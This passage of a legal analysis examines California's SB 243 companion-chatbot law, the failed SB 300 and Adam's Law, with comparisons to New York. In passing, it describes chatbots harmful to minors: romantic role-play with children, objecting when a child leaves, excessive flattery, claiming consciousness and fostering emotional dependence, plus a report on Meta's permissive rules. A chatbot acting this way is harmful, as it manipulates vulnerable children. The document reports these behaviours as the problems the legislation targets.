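An operator has to detect that a user needs a referral before it can make one. ZwillGen thinks this may require real-time monitoring of users' messages and the chatbot's replies. The Future of Privacy Forum points out the risk to privacy, since operators may end up processing and keeping sensitive information about people's mental health. SB 243 bars personal information from the annual reports but doesn't limit how long an operator may keep the conversations.

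Read literally, the word "content" could include a student's question about *Romeo and Juliet* or a supportive conversation with someone whose friend has died by suicide. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because the referral the clause requires is itself a message about suicide.

The suitability warning in section 22604 must appear on the app, the browser version or any other format through which people reach the chatbot. Gunderson Dettmer tells clients to display it prominently and not hide it in their standard terms. This advice is sensible but goes beyond the text, which requires the general notice and the break reminder to be "clear and conspicuous" but doesn't use that phrase for the suitability warning.

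### Duties toward known minors

During 2026, an operator must tell every user it knows is a minor that they are interacting with AI, even if nobody could mistake the chatbot for a person.

The break reminder is due at least every three hours "for continuing companion chatbot interactions". The law does not define "continuing", so it is unclear whether a pause for dinner restarts the three hours. The reminder must be on "by default", which suggests that someone may turn it off, but the clause does not specify who. The interval is long enough that a minor who spent Character.AI's daily average of around two hours in one sitting would not see a reminder.

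The sexual-content clause is narrower than most descriptions of it. An operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from doing either of two things with a known minor:

- producing "visual material of sexually explicit conduct";
- "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct".

SB 243 uses the definition of "sexually explicit conduct" in the federal law on child exploitation, 18 U.S.C. § 2256. The definition covers actual or simulated sexual intercourse, bestiality, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area, but not kissing.

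The clause does not cover romantic role-play. A chatbot can act as a 14-year-old's boyfriend or girlfriend, declare its love and object when the child wants to leave, without producing an image or urging any sexual act. The clause also leaves out much sexual text, such as a description of sex in a story, because it covers only visual material and direct statements about what the minor should do.

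The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff cited an August 2025 Reuters report that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Most such conversations would not breach SB 243 if conducted in words. Yet a 2026 press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office described the law as "preventing chatbots from exposing minors to sexual content", an overstatement much like Newsom's.

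Padilla's follow-up bill, SB 300, proposed to delete "reasonable measures" from the 2025 law, so that operators would have to prevent the explicit material, and to replace "visual" with "facilitating the exchange of". The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the first change would make operators liable "regardless of the measures they take" and that the second would broaden the clause significantly. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA objected that a company that had made every effort to comply could then be liable for a single failure. That objection has some force because chatbots' output is unpredictable, but it also confirms how much leeway the 2025 wording gives operators. Even SB 300 would not have covered a chatbot romance without explicit material.

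### When an operator "knows" a user is a minor

SB 243 does not define "knows" or require an operator to ask anyone's age. On its plain meaning, an operator knows a user is a minor only if it has that information, for example from a birth date entered at sign-up. A 15-year-old who registers as a 20-year-old is not a known minor merely because the company could have guessed the user's real age.

Gunderson Dettmer reads the word more strictly, as covering a company that "reasonably should be aware" of a user's age, a standard lawyers call constructive knowledge. Companies that follow this reading will be safer, but the statute does not contain the quoted phrase.

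The debate over SB 300, which proposed to write "actual knowledge" into the law, added to the confusion. The Assembly's staff called the new wording a clarification, which implies that "knows" already meant actual knowledge. The Senate's staff said it changed the threshold and expanded the law's protections. The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, supported the bill believing that it created "a constructive knowledge standard", the opposite of what the bill said. The Assembly staff's reading fits the 2025 text best.

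SB 243 does not settle whether a company "knows" a user is a minor when the user has typed "I'm 15" into the chat and the company's systems have stored the message, but no employee has read it. ZwillGen advises operators to decide in advance how they will handle chat histories that contain clear signs of age, and to consider applying the protections for minors in those cases.

Age signals under AB 1043, the law on operating systems and app stores that Newsom signed the same day, would settle for many apps whether the operator knows a user is a minor. A developer that receives a signal is deemed to have actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it willfully ignores the signal. ZwillGen doubted that the law required web apps to request a signal, but advised operators to apply one received through an app to the same person's account on the web. As signed, AB 1043 was not due to begin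 until January 1, 2027, the day SB 243's duties toward known minors end. The signals will therefore do little to help apply those duties, though lawyers first expected them to.

### The annual reports

From July 1, 2027, each operator must send the Office of Suicide Prevention a report containing:

- the number of crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal ideation;
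- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions.

The first reports should cover referrals made in 2026, so operators needed to start counting as soon as the law took effect. The office must post data from the reports online. A report may include "only the information listed", which protects users' privacy but also prevents an operator from disclosing anything else in the report, such as how often its chatbot brought up suicide.

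Section 22603 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". ZwillGen infers that simple keyword filters will not be enough. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation", and the law requires a count of referrals, not of ideation. The measurement requirement would make more sense in the earlier versions of the bill, which required a count of cases detected.

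The section gives the office no power to check the figures or penalize an operator that sends none. Private lawsuits are unlikely to enforce the reporting requirement, because few people could show that a missing report had injured them.

### The private right of action

Under section 22605, a person who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" can sue for:

- an injunction, meaning a court order to stop or correct the violation;
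- actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater;
- reasonable attorney's fees and costs.

The injury need not be financial. ZwillGen explains that the $1,000 minimum makes a claim possible even when economic losses are small. In 2026, the Assembly committee's staff paraphrased "injury in fact" as "actual harm", a phrase the section does not use. Courts will have to decide whether the two differ in practice, for instance when a user claims distress but never sought treatment.

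Suppose that in 2026 an operator knows a user is 15, and the user chats for seven hours without a pause and gets no break reminder. The law required two, one by the end of the third hour and another by the end of the sixth. If the user can show that the missing reminders caused an injury, the minimum award is $1,000 if a court treats the whole session as one violation, or $2,000 if it counts each reminder. If the injury led to $5,000 in treatment costs, the user could recover that amount instead. If the user cannot show any injury, there is no award, even though the operator broke the law.

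Sums like these would rarely justify a lawsuit by themselves, so the right to recover attorney's fees is important. An operator that made the same mistake with thousands of users could owe much more in total, but only users who had been injured could recover damages.

SB 243 does not name a public enforcer. Section 22606 preserves duties and remedies under other laws. Gunderson Dettmer warns that plaintiffs may add a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which can make executives personally liable for conduct they directed or authorized. If a court strikes down one part of SB 243, perhaps on First Amendment grounds, a separate clause keeps the rest in force.

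### How New York's 2025 law differs

New York enacted a companion chatbot law in May 2025, which took effect on November 5, almost two months before California's. SB 243 was the first to add protections specifically for minors, though both Gunderson Dettmer and Levi and colleagues presented it as the first state law of its kind.

| Subject | California's SB 243 | New York's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
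| Systems covered | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs | Those designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Where a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors during 2026 | For every user, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours |
| Crisis protocol | Must aim to prevent harmful content and refer users to help | Must make reasonable efforts to detect and address what users express, and refer them to help |
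| Enforcement | Lawsuits by injured people | Lawsuits by the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

The definition in the New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. This gives the maker of a general-purpose chatbot a better argument for exemption than California's "used only for" wording does. New York is stricter on notices. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) shows that its three-hour rule applies to users of any age. California's crisis protocol is broader as written because it must address what the chatbot produces, while the one in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) responds to what the user expresses.

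Enforcement is the largest difference. If the hypothetical teenager lived in New York, the attorney general could seek a penalty under the New York State Senate's *§ 1703. Enforcement* (2025) without proving any injury. But the money would go to a state suicide prevention fund, and Fenwick's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* finds no explicit right for users to sue. New York's approach is better suited to missed notices that hurt nobody in particular, while California's works better for a family that has suffered a serious injury when the prosecutor has other priorities.

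New York later added its own protections for minors through a law Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, which prohibits a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18 starting January 1, 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The banned features include pretending to be human and having lewd conversations with children (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

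## The law in force and its partial replacement, 2026

SB 243's duties have applied since January 1, 2026, but the public has little evidence of how operators meet them. The first annual reports are not due until July 1, 2027. Until then, outsiders rely mostly on the descriptions of crisis protocols that operators must post on their websites and on other information companies choose to announce.

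### Compliance and litigation

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, lists safety measures at six companies:

- Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 in October 2025 and added crisis resources, screen-time notifications and age checks.
- OpenAI announced in September 2025 that parents could link their accounts to a teenager's, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress.
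- Meta introduced parental controls with chat summaries, daily time limits and restrictions on sensitive topics.
- Google tightened its content rules for teenagers who use Gemini.
- Snap blocked drug-related keywords and let parents restrict access to its My AI chatbot.
- xAI launched a children's mode for Grok with content filters and PIN-protected settings.

The committee's staff present these steps as responses to lawsuits and growing concern. OpenAI and xAI announced theirs before Newsom signed SB 243, and Character.AI's ban went further than the law required. The list is therefore weak evidence that SB 243 changed what companies do. It also includes no crisis protocol that a company published to comply with the law.

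No lawsuit, ruling or enforcement action based on SB 243 had attracted wide news coverage by early December 2026. Some may exist, because trial court complaints often go unreported. The best-known cases concern deaths before the law took effect. In the Setzer case, according to the committee's staff, the judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defense and let the suit proceed on a product liability theory. The case has since settled.

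TechNet argued in 2026 that the legislature had "no empirical record" for judging SB 243 and should not add to it yet. TechNet was right about the lack of evidence, but the industry was partly responsible for it. By TechNet's own account, lawmakers removed the audits from SB 243 after "industry engagement" about their burdens.

### SB 300, the attempt to tighten the sexual-content clause

SB 300 began in February 2025 as a bill on public officials' conflicts of interest. On January 5, 2026, Padilla replaced its entire text with amendments to SB 243. The amendments would have removed the words "reasonable measures" from SB 243's sexual-content clause, along with the clause's limit to visual material.

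The pediatricians may have misread the bill's rule on knowledge of age because of its official summary. The summary uses the term "constructive knowledge", while the operative text uses "actual knowledge" (GovBuddy, *SB 300*, 2026).

The trade groups objected that companies could be liable for a single failure. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that, if so, this "raises significant questions about the safety of these products for minors". This is a fair point about products that fail often, but it does not address the concern about a careful company whose chatbot fails once.

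The Senate passed SB 300 38–0 in January, and two Assembly committees approved it over the summer. On August 30, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) records no later action, and the bill died when the two-year session ended. The record gives no reason, but an obvious one is that on August 31 the legislature passed Adam's Law, which deletes the clause SB 300 would have amended.

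### What Adam's Law changes

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and adds a new chapter on children. Most of that chapter takes effect on July 1, 2027.

| Subject | SB 243, for known minors during 2026 | Adam's Law, for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Determining age | No duty to find out | Determine every user's age, or apply the protections for children to everyone |
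| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Always, with a reminder at least every three hours | Repeated "periodically during extended interactions" |
| Break reminder | At least every three hours | "Usage reminders", with no set interval |
| Time limits | None | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures against explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct | Reasonable measures against obscene matter and sexual abuse material |
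| Simulated romance | No provision | Reasonable measures against expressing or simulating romantic interest |
| Independent audits | None | Every two years, with the first generally due by January 1, 2029 |
| Private lawsuits | Anyone injured by a violation; at least $1,000 per violation | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf; no minimum award |
| Public enforcement | No named enforcer | Penalties per affected child of up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one |

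The rule on age is probably the most important change, because an operator can no longer avoid its duties by not knowing who is a minor. For apps, operators will rely mainly on AB 1043's age signals. Where no signal can establish a user's age, as often happens in a web browser, they must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong explain that the attorney general's draft rules under that law would accept facial age estimation, government identification or a cryptographic proof of age that reveals nothing else about the user. The draft rules would not accept a user's own statement of age, such as a ticked box.

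An operator that does not want to check ages can treat every user as a child, but it must then keep the default time limits on each user until it actually knows that the user is an adult. Few makers of general-purpose chatbots are likely to accept a two-hour daily cap on their adult customers.

Services that exclude children have only two main duties: to determine users' ages and to publish how they do it. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because the company does not allow users under 18. This slightly overstates the case, since both duties still apply to adults-only services.

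The time limits are much stricter than the old break reminder, because a session must end after one hour by default. The daily limit covers all of one operator's companion chatbots, so a child who reaches it can still switch to another company's. Parents can adjust both limits if their account is linked to the child's. Otherwise the defaults apply, even to a 17-year-old using a chatbot for homework.

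Other default settings turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Operators may give users aged 16 and 17 some memory by default if the operators have effective controls to stop it from weakening their safety measures.

The new clause on sexual content is broader than the old one because California's definition of obscene matter includes written descriptions, which SB 243 mostly left out. It is also narrower, since that definition covers only patently offensive material without serious value, and some explicit images might fall outside it. The new list has no direct equivalent of SB 243's rule against telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, but it does cover simulating romantic interest, which the chatbot would also be doing in many such conversations.

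That rule on romance closes the largest gap in SB 243's protection of minors, because an operator may now violate the law even if its chatbot produces nothing explicit. Operators must also take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or using flattery out of proportion to the context. Much of this resembles AB 1064, the bill Newsom vetoed, but Adam's Law lets operators offer a product to children as long as they take reasonable measures against the listed behavior.

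Operators that allow children will also need a more detailed crisis protocol. When an operator concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger, it must alert a linked parent or offer the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. The text lets the operator choose between the two, although CalMatters reported that operators would have to alert parents. Separately, once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable.

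The new right to sue is in some ways weaker than SB 243's. Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families can sue over the crisis protocol, default settings, notices and harmful outputs, but only public prosecutors can enforce the rules on age checks, the sale of children's data and audits. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a child was harmed, so they are better placed to act on a fault that affects thousands of users slightly. SB 243's right to sue survives, so a child injured by the lack of a crisis protocol could still claim its $1,000 minimum.

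### The six-month gap in 2027

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | SB 243's duties toward known minors end; the duty to determine age begins |
| July 1, 2027 | Adam's Law's main protections for children begin; operators' first SB 243 reports fall due |
| January 1, 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general's public complaint system and for operators' first tests of their safety controls with children and parents |
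| January 1, 2029 | First audits due from large operators already in the market |
| January 1, 2032 | Operators with under $500 million in annual revenue lose their exemption from audits |

Adam's Law sets no separate date for the deletion of section 22602(c), so SB 243's duties toward known minors end when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The sections that replace them start on July 1. Between those dates, known minors will have no specific right to an AI disclosure, a break reminder or measures against sexual content, and no other part of the act provides these protections.

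The closest candidate is section 21811, the rule on age, which has no delayed start. An operator that chooses not to determine users' ages must apply the protections for children to all users, and a plaintiff might argue that this duty begins in January. But the sections containing those protections will not yet be operative. The operator can also avoid the argument by determining users' ages, and learning that a user is 15 would create no further duty until July.

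In the earlier example, a 15-year-old chats for seven hours without a break reminder. If this happens in December 2026, the operator violates SB 243. If it happens in March 2027, the operator violates neither law's rules on breaks. If it happens in August 2027, the operator violates Adam's Law by letting the session run past one hour, unless a parent has changed the limit.

Minors keep some protection during the gap. The crisis protocol, the suitability warning, the notice for users who would otherwise be misled and the right to sue over a breach of those duties all remain, because they apply to users of every age. Criminal law on child sexual abuse material also stays the same. Although the law will not require it, many operators will probably keep their existing safeguards for minors, since removing them for six months would save little.

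The gap looks like a drafting oversight. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in July, TechNet complained that SB 243 and the new bill would impose different standards for notices and for sexual content. Committee staff suggested aligning the standards. A later version of the bill deleted SB 243's duties toward known minors, as successive CalMatters summaries (2026) show. The legislature delayed the new duties but not the deletion. The act also has no provision for claims over violations during 2026, so lawyers may argue about whether those claims survive.

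### How much of the September 2025 losses came back

| Removed or narrowed in September 2025 | Under Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| Limits on unpredictable rewards and encouragement of more use | Partly restored for children, through limits on notifications and on discouraging breaks or urging a child to return; no rule on unpredictable rewards |
| Repeated notice to every user that the chatbot is not human | Restored for children only, without a fixed interval |
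| Independent audits with a public summary | Restored for child safety |
| Counts of suicidal ideation and of times a chatbot raised the subject | Not restored |
| Coverage of smart speakers and of some game and business bots | Not restored |

Adults regain almost nothing. The audits are the clearest thing regained, but they start late and will not at first cover smaller operators, which may include the makers of many dedicated companion apps. Operators must post a high-level summary of each audit online and send a fuller summary to the attorney general, who can request the whole report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential.

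The act contains two versions of the audit section, with the same audit deadlines and the same exemption for smaller operators. The first sets its own rules for auditors' independence and applies only if another bill, AB 1405, does not become law. The second omits those rules. CalMatters reported that Newsom signed two bills on standards for AI auditors in the same week, so the second version probably applies.

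### Who backed Adam's Law

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots. Other child-safety groups attacked the measure's contents and OpenAI's role in writing its own rules. Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure had "numerous loopholes". The sponsors halted the effort, and Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks built on the measure's framework in the legislature.

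The industry's main coalition opposed the new bill unless lawmakers amended it, but the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called it "an important step in the right direction". The coalition preferred legislation, which it could negotiate, to a ballot measure.

By July, the bill's supporters included Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, both of which had dropped their support for SB 243. They said this bill would give children important protections. The Children's Advocacy Institute had opposed the bill in April, according to an earlier Senate analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, but now offered to support it if lawmakers added more provisions from a New York bill based on AB 1064. The July version did not ban simulated romance, but the final law does, so this pressure probably had some effect. Two other former critics of SB 243, Tech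 Oversight California and the state's pediatricians, were not on the July list of supporters, although the pediatricians backed SB 300.

OpenAI announced its support after the bill passed. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, said the company believed the law would "set the standard for AI youth safety". A year earlier, OpenAI had favored efforts in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Forlini describes its part in the negotiations as a reversal of strategy. A source told Forlini that the talks were sometimes intense. OpenAI said that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic were equally involved.

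The law suits OpenAI better than AB 1064 would have. Teenagers can keep using ChatGPT, and the company had already announced parental controls and distress alerts much like the ones the law requires. A startup without those systems will have more to build. OpenAI's support for the law may still be sincere.

Adam Raine's parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward" in the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The Assembly passed the bill 64–4 and the Senate 39–0.

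### The remaining objections

**Age checks and privacy.** AB 1043's signal gives only an age bracket, which limits what an operator learns about a user. Privacy is a greater problem on the web, where adults may have to have their faces scanned or show identification to use a chatbot without restrictions. The draft rules would allow more private methods but would not require operators to offer them. The industry also complained that the bill effectively banned any use of children's data. Lawmakers largely resolved this by letting operators use the data to provide the service, protect users and comply with the law. Operators still may not sell the data, and they generally may not use personal information from a child's chats to target advertising. They may show age-appropriate ads based on an interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session, provided they do not use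 that information to profile the child.

The American Innovators Network argued that the cost of annual risk assessments and audits would burden startups most. The final law requires an assessment only before an operator releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and lets one assessment cover several similar products. Together with the audit exemption, this addresses much of the objection, though startups still have to assess and reduce risks. The Senate Committee on Appropriations had also expected significant state costs from new regulations and an annual public report by the attorney general (*SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026), but the final text requires neither.

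TechNet's complaint about duplicate duties toward minors no longer applies, because SB 243 no longer imposes any. Its complaint about two crisis protocols still applies, though one protocol could probably satisfy both laws, since the newer law also requires a referral to a crisis service and adds further steps. The three ways to sue that TechNet warned about, two private and one public, all remain, but lawmakers removed punitive damages from the new chapter.

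The bill's July version prohibited "excessively sycophantic" responses, a term opponents called too subjective to apply. The final wording, "excessive praise or flattery", is plainer but hardly more exact. On the First Amendment, the committee's staff argued that the state can restrict an AI system operating on its own, and that the bill mainly targeted content that an adult could be held liable for saying to a child. That argument works well for encouragement of self-harm but poorly for flattery or a claim to have feelings, which an adult can lawfully express to a child.
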